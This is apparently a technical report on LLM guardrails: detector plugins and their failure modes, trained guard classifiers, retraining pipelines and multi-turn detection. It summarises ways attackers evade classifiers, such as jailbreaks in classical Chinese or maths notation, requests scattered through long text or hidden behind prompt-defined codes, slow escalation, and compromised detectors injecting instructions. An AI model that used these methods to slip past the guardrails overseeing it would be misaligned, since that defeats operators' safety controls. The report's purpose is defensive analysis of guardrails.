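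LiteLLM's generic interface fails closed by default. The operator can relax this for network failures only, or for every kind of error. In both cases a valid verdict of "block" still counts. LiteLLM warns that the broader setting is a complete bypass on failure, and it logs each bypass at the highest level of severity so that the operator can set an alert. It can also repeat a check that times out, up to five times, but each attempt gets the full time limit again:

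longest delay = time limit × (retries + 1).

With a time limit of 5 seconds and one retry, a user could wait 10 seconds. LiteLLM recommends retries only for detectors that can safely receive the same message twice. A detector that counts a user's suspicious messages, for example, might count a retried message twice.

Bernstein treats a detector crash as a critical finding. By default, its guardrail blocks any call with a finding rated "warning" or higher, so a detector that crashes on every call would block every call. The program may keep running with the faulty detector temporarily out of service, according to Bernstein, but the agent would still be unable to act. If a detector fails to load, however, Bernstein only logs the error and continues with the guardrails it has, so the faulty detector checks nothing.

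Bernstein's detectors also return a pass when the application has not supplied the data they read. According to Bernstein, an application that fills in only two fields still gets a pass from eight of the ten detectors. Someone reading the log might take those passes as evidence of safety. A contract with a separate verdict for "not checked" would prevent this.

Cisco says that when DefenseClaw can't read a custom scanner's output, it records an error and returns "allow". That is reasonable for a new scanner on trial, but not for the only check on outgoing customer data. An operator is better off setting this behaviour for each detector, as LiteLLM allows. A company might block tool calls that move money if their detector fails, but let messages through if a check for rude language fails.

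### Scores on different scales

Results from different detectors can share a format but differ in meaning. Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails*, the catalogue of detectors that any-guardrail supports, includes a moderation service that rates severity from 0 to 7, judges that grade a reply from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, and classifiers that answer yes or no. All of them return the same object. *Types*, another part of the documentation, gives an example of this object with a yes-or-no field, an explanation and a score.

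Suppose a developer rescales all detector scores to run from 0 to 1. A severity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 7 becomes 4/7, or 0.57. A grade of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. If the core blocks at 0.7, it blocks the message with the grade of 4 and passes the one with the severity of 4, although the rescaled scores don't show that the blocked message is more dangerous. A higher grade may even mean less danger, since a 4 out of 5 for quality usually means a good answer.

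A field's name does not always make clear what its number means. In Cisco's sample scanner, a message that leaks internal material gets a confidence of 0.85 and a clean message gets 1.0. The number is the scanner's confidence in its own verdict, so a core that treated it as a risk score would rank the clean message as riskier. Meta describes LlamaFirewall's score as the trustworthiness of the decision, but in its examples the attack scores high and the harmless question scores low, so the score looks much more like a measure of risk.

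A badly scaled detector can distort the combined result. The formula that prompt-shield uses is

combined score = highest confidence + 0.05 × (number of detectors − 1),

where the number presumably counts only the detectors that fired. With the default threshold of 0.7, a detector that habitually returns 0.75 for harmless text would cause a block each time, however reliable the others were. The developer of prompt-shield acknowledges that the formula ignores each detector's track record. A replacement that gives more weight to accurate detectors is still in development.

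Operators can avoid most of this by testing each new detector on a labelled sample of their own traffic and choosing a separate threshold for it, such as the one at which it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The core would then combine the detectors' verdicts instead of their raw scores. This takes more work than installing a plugin, and operators would have to repeat it whenever a new version of a detector changed its scores.

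### Detectors that see every prompt

A detector has to read the text it checks, so an outside company that supplies one may receive everything users write. LiteLLM lists about 40 guardrail products from other organisations. Some run on the operator's own machines, but many receive prompts and replies over the network. One of these, from Rubrik, also logs all requests and responses. Through the generic interface, LiteLLM can send the user's email address, user ID, team and organisation along with the message, although a detector that looks for injected instructions needs none of these.

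Outside detectors may also be able to change the conversation. If a detector returns more or fewer messages than it received, LiteLLM replaces the whole conversation with the returned messages. An attacker who took over such a detector could add instructions, making the guardrail a route for prompt injection.

One protection is to limit what a detector can access. According to *Add a custom scanner*, DefenseClaw runs custom scanners as isolated processes with no network access unless the operator grants it, so by default a scanner could read a message but not send it anywhere. Masking personal details before a message reaches the detector, as in Cloudera's sequence, also helps if the detector does not need them.

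In LiteLLM, an administrator decides whether to approve a detector for the registry after seeing its name, team, address and who submitted it. The approval applies to the address, so the company behind it can replace the software there at any time without asking again.

Signed manifests provide a stronger check on software that the operator installs. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose them for plugins, which they call packs, in AI systems at financial institutions. Their packs add data sources, agent roles and skills, but the procedure would suit detectors too:

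1. The publisher writes a manifest with the pack's name, version and author, and a list of what it needs to use, such as tools, document collections and types of model. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key.
2. The operator keeps a registry of the publishers' public keys, which can verify signatures. At installation, the system refuses a pack that has no signature or that requests more than the operator has permitted.
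3. If a pack requests access to something new, the operator can install it, but it stays switched off until the operator approves it. The system records the approval in an audit log.
4. An upgrade that requests more access goes through verification again and needs approval from a named person, with a written justification.

The log entries for installing, verifying, enabling, disabling and upgrading a pack each include a fingerprint of the manifest and the operator's identity. After an incident, an investigator could use these entries to find out which version was running and who had allowed it.

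Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested this design in operation. Even if it works as intended, a signature shows only who published a pack and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the publisher is honest or the detector is any good. A detector's manifest would also have to state which hook points the detector reads, whether it can alter text and whether it can use the network. None of this would cover a remote service, because the operator never receives the software that runs there.

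### When the maintainers leave

Detectors need ongoing maintenance, but Protect AI has stopped maintaining both the LLM Guard toolkit and its models, and the code repository is archived, according to Cankurt in *LLM Guard*. The last release was in May 2025. Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, dates the archiving to 9 July 2026 and says that development had slowed after Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. Ben advises users to migrate, but writes for Grepture, which has an interest in that advice because it sells a replacement. Cankurt also recommends that new users choose something else.

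Many applications may be affected. Before *llm-guard* was archived, Cloudsmith showed about 59,800 weekly downloads, but there were probably far fewer users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The package still installs and runs, so an operator might not notice the change.

As Ben points out, though, Protect AI will not fix security flaws found in LLM Guard. Flaws in the many libraries it depends on are also a problem, because a fix may exist only in a version that LLM Guard cannot use. When a provider introduces a new format for its access keys, the scanner for leaked keys won't detect them. The injection classifier won't be updated for new attacks.

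The modular design makes it easier to stop using LLM Guard. It has 35 scanners, but Ben says that most teams use only a few, usually those for personal information, leaked keys, prompt injection and sometimes toxicity. A team can replace these one at a time and keep the others until it finds substitutes. But some scanners depend on each other. The Anonymize scanner swaps personal details for placeholders and stores the originals, and the Deanonymize scanner uses that store to put them back in the reply, so a team that replaces one will have to replace both.

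A team could also maintain its own fork (a separate copy) of the code or use someone else's. PyPI carries a fork whose maintainers promise security patches, bug fixes and regular releases. Before relying on it, an operator should check whether those releases have appeared and who is making them, since the software will have access to every prompt it scans.

Operators who never installed LLM Guard can still be running a model that Protect AI has abandoned. The default trained classifier in prompt-shield is Protect AI's deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2. The developer of prompt-shield can keep adding detectors and rules around this model, but Protect AI will not retrain it. Operators can choose another model in the configuration file without changing the core, but they first have to know that the current one has been abandoned.

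## The case for one trained guard model that is retrained

A developer can avoid most of the work of registering, scaling and maintaining separate detectors by training one guard model to recognise every threat. When a new attack appears, the developer adds examples of it to the training data, retrains the model and replaces the old version. The core still makes one call per message, so checking for twenty threats takes no longer than checking for five.

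Retraining a single guard model should work well if attacks resemble each other, and to some extent they do. An attacker can hide the same forbidden request in a poem, a translation exercise or a piece of code. A model trained on many of these disguises may recognise a new one, whereas separately trained detectors cannot pool what they have learned. A single model also assesses all the evidence in a message together, so several weak signs can add up even if none would trigger a specialised detector.

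With only one score, the operator does not need a rule for combining scores. One threshold is enough if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the messages scored 0.7 are attacks. Training does not guarantee calibration, and a calibrated score can become inaccurate when attacks become more or less common, but it is easier to check the calibration of one score than of ten.

ServiceNow, a business software company, argues for a single model in *AprielGuard* (2025). Many guardrails use one model to find harmful content and another to find injections and jailbreaks. ServiceNow says this makes guardrails slower and harder to deploy. Its guard model has 8 billion parameters and checks for both in one call. It returns a separate verdict for each, because a message can be an attack without containing harmful content, as when someone makes a translation app return a silly phrase.

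### From written rules to trained classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses trained classifiers to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation. It has two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, but both learn from the same written rules, and the developers meet a new threat by changing the rules and the data. They build the classifiers in five steps:

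1. They write a constitution, which is a list in ordinary language of what the assistant may and may not help with. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and obtaining restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out any refusals.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers do not depend on particular wordings.
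4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, including attacks spread over several turns.
5. The developers train the classifiers on all of this, together with harmless text from contractors.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. Without them, a classifier could learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete, because users see the words as the model produces them. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. If *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

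loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows when the classifier is confident and wrong. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much this counts.

During training, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

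with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The maximum matches how the guardrail works in use, since one high score stops the reply for good. But if training used the maximum from the start, only the highest-scoring token would receive a correction each time, which can make training unstable.

### What attackers managed against the classifiers

Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Participants had ten questions to try. An LLM compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and the answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail. Anthropic told participants how the system worked,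 and after a first attempt it usually told them which answers had counted.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions even at half detail, and none answered more than five at full detail. Many of the better reports exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by producing answers so long that they matched the grader's list.

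In a separate comparison on a random sample of the bounty prompts, 14% of attacks got past the model's own training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

However, the version in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site. That rate is too high for a product, and a guardrail that blocks so much traffic will stop many attacks just by refusing so often.

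Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. The constitution for this version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, attack success fell from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People usually quote these figures, but the bounty participants had not attacked this version.

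The Decoder reported that Anthropic also put a demo online from 3 to 10 February 2025 for anyone to attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty. The jailbreak was probably found in the demo, since Sharma and colleagues report none from the earlier programme.

### The successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, described two weaknesses of the first design, both caused by judging prompts and replies separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it, so that the input classifier did not detect it. An attacker could also set up a code in the prompt, so that the reply looked harmless to an output classifier that had not seen the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange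 classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

This took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic screened traffic first with a classifier that needs less compute. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from numbers inside the assistant's own model as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. The system escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier and decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

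The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
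| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of compute, and Anthropic puts its overhead at about 1%. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when measured the same way. Anthropic describes a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different measurements.

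The improvement in security is also uncertain because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If they turned up independently, there would be a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate. The bounty rules and questions also changed between tests.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bounty participants also found none against the third system in the table, but experts working outside the bounty later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

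Cunningham and colleagues' final system combines the probe with an external classifier, so it is not strictly a single guard model. They combine them because the two detectors' mistakes overlap less than those of two external classifiers, which is an argument for more than one detector. But both learn from the same kind of training data, and Anthropic can update both by changing that data. A company that only sends queries to someone else's model could not use such a probe, because it has no access to the numbers inside the model.

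### How Sangfor automated retraining

Anthropic's papers show that trained classifiers can be strong while using little compute, but not how quickly a developer can update them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on speed. It describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has used since April 2026 to update its guard model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model labels each request or exchange as harmful or benign, and gives a category and a reason.

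Two kinds of failure trigger an update. In one, a familiar harmful request appears in a new form, such as classical Chinese. Sangfor's security staff collect these techniques from customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums. In the other, the wording is ordinary but the guard model never learned that the content was harmful. For instance, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for gambling advice.

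Customers find most of these missing categories, but SESG also looks for them in live traffic. It turns each conversation *x* into an embedding φ(*x*) and calculates a novelty score,

s(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′))],

where the sum covers the ten training examples *x*′ nearest to *x*. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the ten cosines average 0.9, the novelty score is 0.1, and if they average 0.4, it is 0.6.

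SESG scores each training example by comparing it with the rest, then sets aside any conversation that scores higher than 99% of those examples. Even if live traffic were exactly like the training data, about 10,000 conversations in a million would exceed this threshold. SESG therefore groups these conversations by similarity and reports only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

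Once staff confirm a threat, they give SESG a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, the models work out its rules and apply them to both harmful and benign plain requests, so that the guard model does not learn to treat all classical Chinese as an attack. For a new category, such as gambling, both halves cover the same subject. A harmful example might be a request for a betting system, and a benign one might be a request for advice on persuading a relative to stop gambling. If the benign examples were about other subjects, the guard model could do well in training by blocking every mention of gambling.

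After checking the labels, SESG runs the deployed guard model eight times on each example. An example is "hard" if the model makes any mistake or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. The hard examples tend to be mostly harmful or mostly harmless, because a model facing a new threat usually either misses it or blocks everything that looks like it. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones to reduce the imbalance. It adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones for the class that the model handles better, and a quarter as many for the other class.

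Suppose 1,000 harmful examples and 400 benign ones are hard for the model. SESG would keep those 1,400 and add 250 easy harmful examples and 200 easy benign ones. The ratio of harmful to benign examples would drop from 2.5 to about 2.1.

Ming and colleagues tested this rebalancing on gambling advice. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 was 90.1 with hard examples alone, 94.0 with the two proportions reversed and 98.6 with SESG's own proportions. But using all 4,000 examples gave 97.3. For role-play jailbreaks, using all the examples gave 98.5 and rebalancing gave 98.4. The main benefit of rebalancing therefore seems to be a smaller training set, which matters because SESG reuses the retained examples in every later round.

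After training, SESG tests the new model and acts on the result:

| Test result | What SESG does |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generates new training data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploys the model |
| Anything else | Repairs the model with further training and tests it again |

The repair uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each example several times and training favours the correct attempts. Training penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. If a repaired model still falls short, SESG goes back to generating data. If repairs for a threat fail repeatedly, the threat goes to Sangfor's staff.

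### What the updates achieved

A typical round takes 16 hours. Staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing the description. Generating data takes about five hours, checking it takes three, and training takes six on eight data-centre graphics processors. A round that needs a repair takes 24 hours. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat.

Ming and colleagues say that SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time that manual work does. That is about right when a 16-hour round replaces 90 hours of manual work, but in the least favourable case, 24 hours against 40, SESG takes three fifths of the time. Customers wait longer than 16 to 24 hours for protection, because those figures exclude the time before anyone notices the threat and the release review afterwards.

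Sangfor faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and SESG closed 14 of them. Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six. They number the versions of the guard model from v0, which was in use at the end of March, to v6. Each later version adds training on one more threat, in the order shown. The table gives F1 scores on test sets drawn mainly from live traffic.

| Threat | v0 | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it | v6 |
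|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese jailbreaks | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling advice | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

These results only partly support the idea that one model learns what attacks have in common. If the model had learned this, training on some threats should have made it much better at detecting the others. Five rounds of training on other threats raised F1 on mathematical jailbreaks from 58.0 to 68.7, whereas one round on those jailbreaks raised it to 97.0.

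The model generalised to other attacks that used the same technique. When it first trained on classical Chinese jailbreaks, its F1 score also rose from 74.8 to 94.0 on a separate set that Ming and colleagues had rebuilt from a published attack. But each new threat still needed its own batch of examples, just as it would need its own detector in a modular guardrail.

Ming and colleagues also compare v6 with eight guard models from other developers, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Most of them do much worse on the six threats. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because Sangfor chose threats that its own guard model had missed and then trained on them, while the other developers had no chance to do the same. Some of the categories also reflect Sangfor's policies. For example, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on misinformation about territory, probably because Meta never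 trained it to detect that.

The study describes Sangfor's own product, and several of its authors work there. Most of the traffic is single requests, so SESG trains only on single requests or single exchanges. The evidence does not show whether this kind of retraining would help against multi-turn attacks. The one threat SESG could not handle was an attack in a language with little training text. The language models that generate SESG's data are weak in such languages, so the problem would probably recur with other attacks of this kind.

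Sangfor deliberately has a person confirm threats, because if unusual traffic could start a training round by itself, attackers could send misleading messages to corrupt the training data. In the *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) experiments, an LLM plays the attacker, and a guard model for agents is trained on the resulting cases over ten rounds. Generating attacks with a developer's own model avoids the risk from hostile traffic, but it may miss techniques that real attackers invent.

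### Whether retraining damages old skills

Neural networks can lose old abilities when developers train them on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a serious objection to a single guard model, because training it to detect gambling content might make it worse at spotting jailbreaks. Adding a detector to a modular guardrail leaves the other detectors unchanged.

SESG deals with this by starting each round from the same base model and training on all the data it has kept. A faulty version does no lasting damage because the next version does not build on it. In Ming and colleagues' results, no threat's F1 fell more than 1.5 points below its score when the model first trained on that threat.

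The model also kept its general ability. Its average F1 on six public benchmarks of harmful content rose from 85.3 for v0 to 86.8 for v6. Five scores rose and one fell by 0.2 points.

The one noticeable dip was on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 when the model was trained on gambling, then recovered to 77.0 in the next round. SESG's deployment rule covers the earlier threats but not these general benchmarks, and it would have allowed a four-point drop anyway. The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a skill could lose five points in every round without blocking deployment. That did not happen here, but an operator who copies the method should also compare each version's score with the best earlier one.

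Six rounds are also a fairly easy test. Sangfor trained v0 on about 200,000 examples, and each round added at most about 2,800. If SESG kept the original data, new threats made up less than a tenth of the training set by v6. The F1 scores don't show how much harmless customer traffic each version blocked, and that amount could rise even while benchmark scores stay level.

### Guard models that read the policy

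Some changes need no retraining if the guard model reads the operator's rules each time it judges a message. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an ordinary classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, so changing the policy means labelling new examples and retraining. The new models take the policy and the text together, reason about them and return a decision. A gaming forum that decides to ban posts about cheating could write a rule and apply it the same day.

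This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, and in some recent launches this kind of checking took as much as 16% of the total. To reduce this, OpenAI often runs small classifiers first and sends only the relevant text to the reasoning model. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

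OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. A mistake on any policy counts as a failure, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score about 48%.

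Guard models with fixed categories do far worse on rules they have never seen. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several models on DynaBench, the *DynaGuard* (2025) set of conversations with custom rules. Qwen3Guard-8B, which has fixed categories, caught 2.3% of violations. DynaGuard-8B, which reads the rules, caught 68.9%.

The Feng team's guard model takes a policy of up to 100 rules and lists the rules an agent has broken. Its training data include pairs in which the agent does the same thing but the policy differs, so the model has to use the policy to get both right. On the team's own test, the version with 4 billion parameters was accurate 89.3% of the time, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built, it was accurate 71.8% of the time, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard-8B. Each model does better on its own developers'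 data, so its score there isn't a good guide to how well it would follow a policy that somebody else wrote.

A guard model also may not fully follow the policy it receives. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment using conversations in which someone had broken a rule. Deleting that rule from the policy made "safe" the correct verdict, but DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Special training seems to have taught DynaGuard-8B to recognize typical violations but made it somewhat worse at following the rules it is given. If an operator relaxes a policy, the guardrail could therefore still enforce the old one.

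A written policy also helps more with new kinds of harm than with new ways of disguising harmful requests. An operator can add a one-sentence rule against gambling advice, but if the guard model cannot understand classical Chinese, a rule against classical Chinese jailbreaks may not help it much. Fixing that probably still requires new training data or a better model.

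## Checking each message alone or remembering the conversation

Whether a guardrail has one guard model or many small detectors, its designers also have to decide how much of the conversation should affect each verdict. The pupil who gets an essay out of the homework assistant one sentence at a time never asks for a finished answer, so a detector that reads only the latest message has nothing to object to. Designers can choose between four approaches:

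| Design | What the detector reads at each turn | What the guardrail stores between turns |
|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | The new message | Nothing |
| Recent transcript | The new message and earlier turns | Nothing |
| Running risk score | The new message | A number for the risk so far |
| Record of steps | The new message | Which steps of a known attack pattern have occurred |

A stateless detector can still read the whole conversation. The application usually sends the model the full transcript with every new message, and the guardrail can pass the same text to the detector. The detector reads it, returns a verdict and keeps none of the text.

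Even a running score doesn't always need storage. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes one for a proxy, a gateway that receives the full history with each request. The proxy can therefore rescore every earlier message each time. Rescoring takes almost no compute with the pattern rules Corll uses, but it would take a lot with an LLM judge.

A product's documentation may not make clear which design it uses. LiteLLM's *Pillar Security* describes a commercial detector that checks only the user's input before the model runs, then the full conversation after the model replies. The detector connects through LiteLLM's generic interface, which doesn't supply the earlier messages when requesting a check on a reply. Pillar presumably stores those messages from the earlier call and matches them by session ID, which would make it stateful.

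### Why many detectors are stateless

Stateless detectors are easier to run. Any server can check any message, so an operator can handle more traffic by adding servers, and no conversation history is lost if one crashes. Several detectors can also check a message in parallel, without waiting for an update from the previous turn.

Detectors that check each message alone also give repeatable verdicts. If a user complains about a refusal, an engineer can run the logged message through the detector again and get the same answer, unless the detector is an LLM judge with some randomness in its output. If the detector keeps a running score, the engineer also needs the score from that moment.

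Checking each message alone also makes caching more useful. DefenseClaw and similar guardrails can reuse a stored verdict when the same text comes back. A transcript grows with every turn, so a detector that reads transcripts will rarely receive exactly the same text twice.

Stateless detectors also don't need to keep a record of each user. The guardrail may still log what it checks, but the operator can delete or shorten those logs without making the detector worse.

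### What shows only across turns

The argument for looking beyond one message is that some harmful conversations contain no harmful message. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, put this formally. Let g(t) be a risk score based on turn t alone, and G(t) one that also takes the earlier turns into account. They are interested in conversations that break the policy as a whole, and for which

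max g(t) < τ but max G(t) ≥ θ,

where τ and θ are the alarm thresholds for the two scores. The definition says nothing about how common these conversations are.

In an example from *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), an agent with a daily limit of 500 credits tries to move 600 by transferring 350 and then 250. Checking each transfer alone would approve both, because each is under the limit, while a check that keeps the day's total would refuse the second.

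This is a good argument against reading one message at a time, but it doesn't show that a guardrail needs stored memory. A detector that read the whole transcript would find both transfers if they happened in the same conversation. If the agent made the first transfer that morning in a different conversation, the guardrail would need a stored total to catch the problem.

The other argument for stored memory is that it reduces computation. Suppose each turn adds 300 tokens. Over 30 turns, a detector that rereads the whole conversation every turn processes 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 139,500 tokens, compared with 9,000 if it reads each turn once. Inference software can reduce the computation by saving intermediate results for unchanged text, but then the operator is still storing state.

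An operator could instead give the detector only the last few turns, but an attack that lasts longer than this window can escape detection, as Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext*. Their detector summarizes the conversation in a few thousand numbers, which a neural network updates after each message.

A compact state uses fewer resources than a full transcript because it leaves out information, but that information is sometimes necessary for detecting a threat. If the sixth message changes the meaning of the second, a detector with the transcript can process the second message again, whereas a running score contains only the original assessment of it. A compact state also makes the detector harder to update, because a new version can process an old transcript but may not be able to interpret numbers that the previous version's neural network produced.

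### A running score, step by step

A simple running score fades the old total a little at each turn and adds the score of the new message:

Rₜ = 0.8 × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ,

where sₜ is the score that an ordinary stateless detector gives to message *t*, and R starts at 0. Suppose the guardrail blocks any single message that scores 0.7 or more, and also raises an alarm when R reaches 1.5. An attacker escalates slowly:

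| Turn | Message score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.65 |

No single message scores as high as 0.7, but the running score raises the alarm on turn 5. The same five scores in reverse order would peak at 1.44 and raise no alarm, because fading gives recent messages more weight.

Suppose a nurse is asking about dangerous drug doses, and every message scores 0.35. The running score climbs to 1.46 on turn 8 and 1.52 on turn 9, which raises the alarm even though the ninth question is no more suspicious than the first. If every message had scored 0.25, the running score would never have gone above 1.25, however long the conversation lasted.

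A steady score of *s* moves R toward *s* / (1 − 0.8), or 5*s*. Any steady score above 0.3 will therefore eventually raise the alarm, even though the threshold for a single message is 0.7. Long conversations with steady, moderate scores are most likely to come from people with a legitimate reason to discuss a sensitive subject, such as nurses, security engineers and people going through a crisis. A guardrail tested only on short, harmless conversations could look accurate and still interrupt many of these people.

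The operator can tune the formula, but each adjustment has a drawback. With the alarm level raised to 1.75, the guardrail would never flag the nurse, but it would also miss the attack on turn 5 and catch it on turn 6 only if the attacker's next message scored about 0.43 or more. Making earlier scores fade faster would also help the nurse, but it would make an attack harder to detect if its steps were far apart. Without any fading, even the conversation scoring 0.25 per message would reach 1.5 on turn 6.

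Corll mentions CUSUM, a method for detecting changes in a series of measurements, as a model for scores of this kind. It adds up only the amount by which each score exceeds an expected level *k*:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − *k*).

With *k* = 0.35, the nurse's total stays at 0 and the attacker's reaches 0.60 on turn 5, so an alarm at 0.5 would separate them. But the operator has to know what scores to expect, and a hospital's assistant needs a different *k* from a shop's. If the nurse's messages scored 0.40 instead, the total would grow by 0.05 each turn and reach the alarm level on turn 10.

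Averaging the scores would protect the nurse but defeat the purpose. However the operator weights the turns, the average of the attacker's five scores cannot exceed the highest of them, 0.6, so it never reaches 0.7. Corll shows that if every message scores 0.5, a weighted average stays at 0.5 after any number of turns. Corll's alternative is

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a rule + bonuses,

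with a maximum of 1 and a block at 0.7. The bonuses are for matches in several categories, scores that keep rising, and repeated attempts at nearly the same message. If one message in four scores 0.3 and the others score 0, the total is 0.41 and the conversation continues. If all four score 0.5 in the same category, the total is 0.95.

This formula uses the share of messages that match rather than their number, so two matches out of two count for as much as twenty out of twenty. Occasional matches in a long conversation won't gradually push the total towards the threshold. However, the formula relies on detectors that return exactly 0 for most harmless text, as pattern rules do. A trained classifier usually gives all text at least a small score. If the proxy counted every score above 0 as a match, a conversation in which every message scored 0.25 would total 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, and the proxy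 would block it.

False alarms from a running score can also affect later messages. After the alarm on turn 5 in the table, R fades only to 1.32, so a score of 0.19 on the next message would set off the alarm again. A user who rephrased a question politely might still get a refusal, which is a reason to respond to the score with something milder than a block. Mishra and colleagues use their thresholds to trigger warnings, and suggest that an operator could also switch to a stricter policy or ask the user to confirm their identity.

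### Recording which steps have occurred

A guardrail can avoid adding up suspicion by looking for particular sequences of events. For the homework assistant, a rule might have three states:

1. *Start*. If the pupil asks for a finished essay, move to *goal known*.
2. *Goal known*. If the pupil's next message asks the assistant to continue and the reply contains part of the essay, move to *alarm*. Otherwise return to *start*, unless the pupil has asked for the essay again.
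3. *Alarm*. Stay here.

The guardrail needs to store only the current state and the turns that led to it. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this kind. Each rule needs at most three states, and an alarm lists the turns and facts that matched the rule. A reviewer can check that list against the conversation, whereas a running score such as 1.65 gives them much less information to check.

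A nurse could ask about drug doses all day without getting any closer to an alarm, as long as the conversation never matched a forbidden sequence. But these rules detect only sequences that someone has written down. The homework rule would miss a pupil who never asks for a finished essay but asks for it one sentence at a time. The rules also depend on another detector to recognise each step in ordinary language. If that detector misses a request to continue, the rule never reaches *alarm*.

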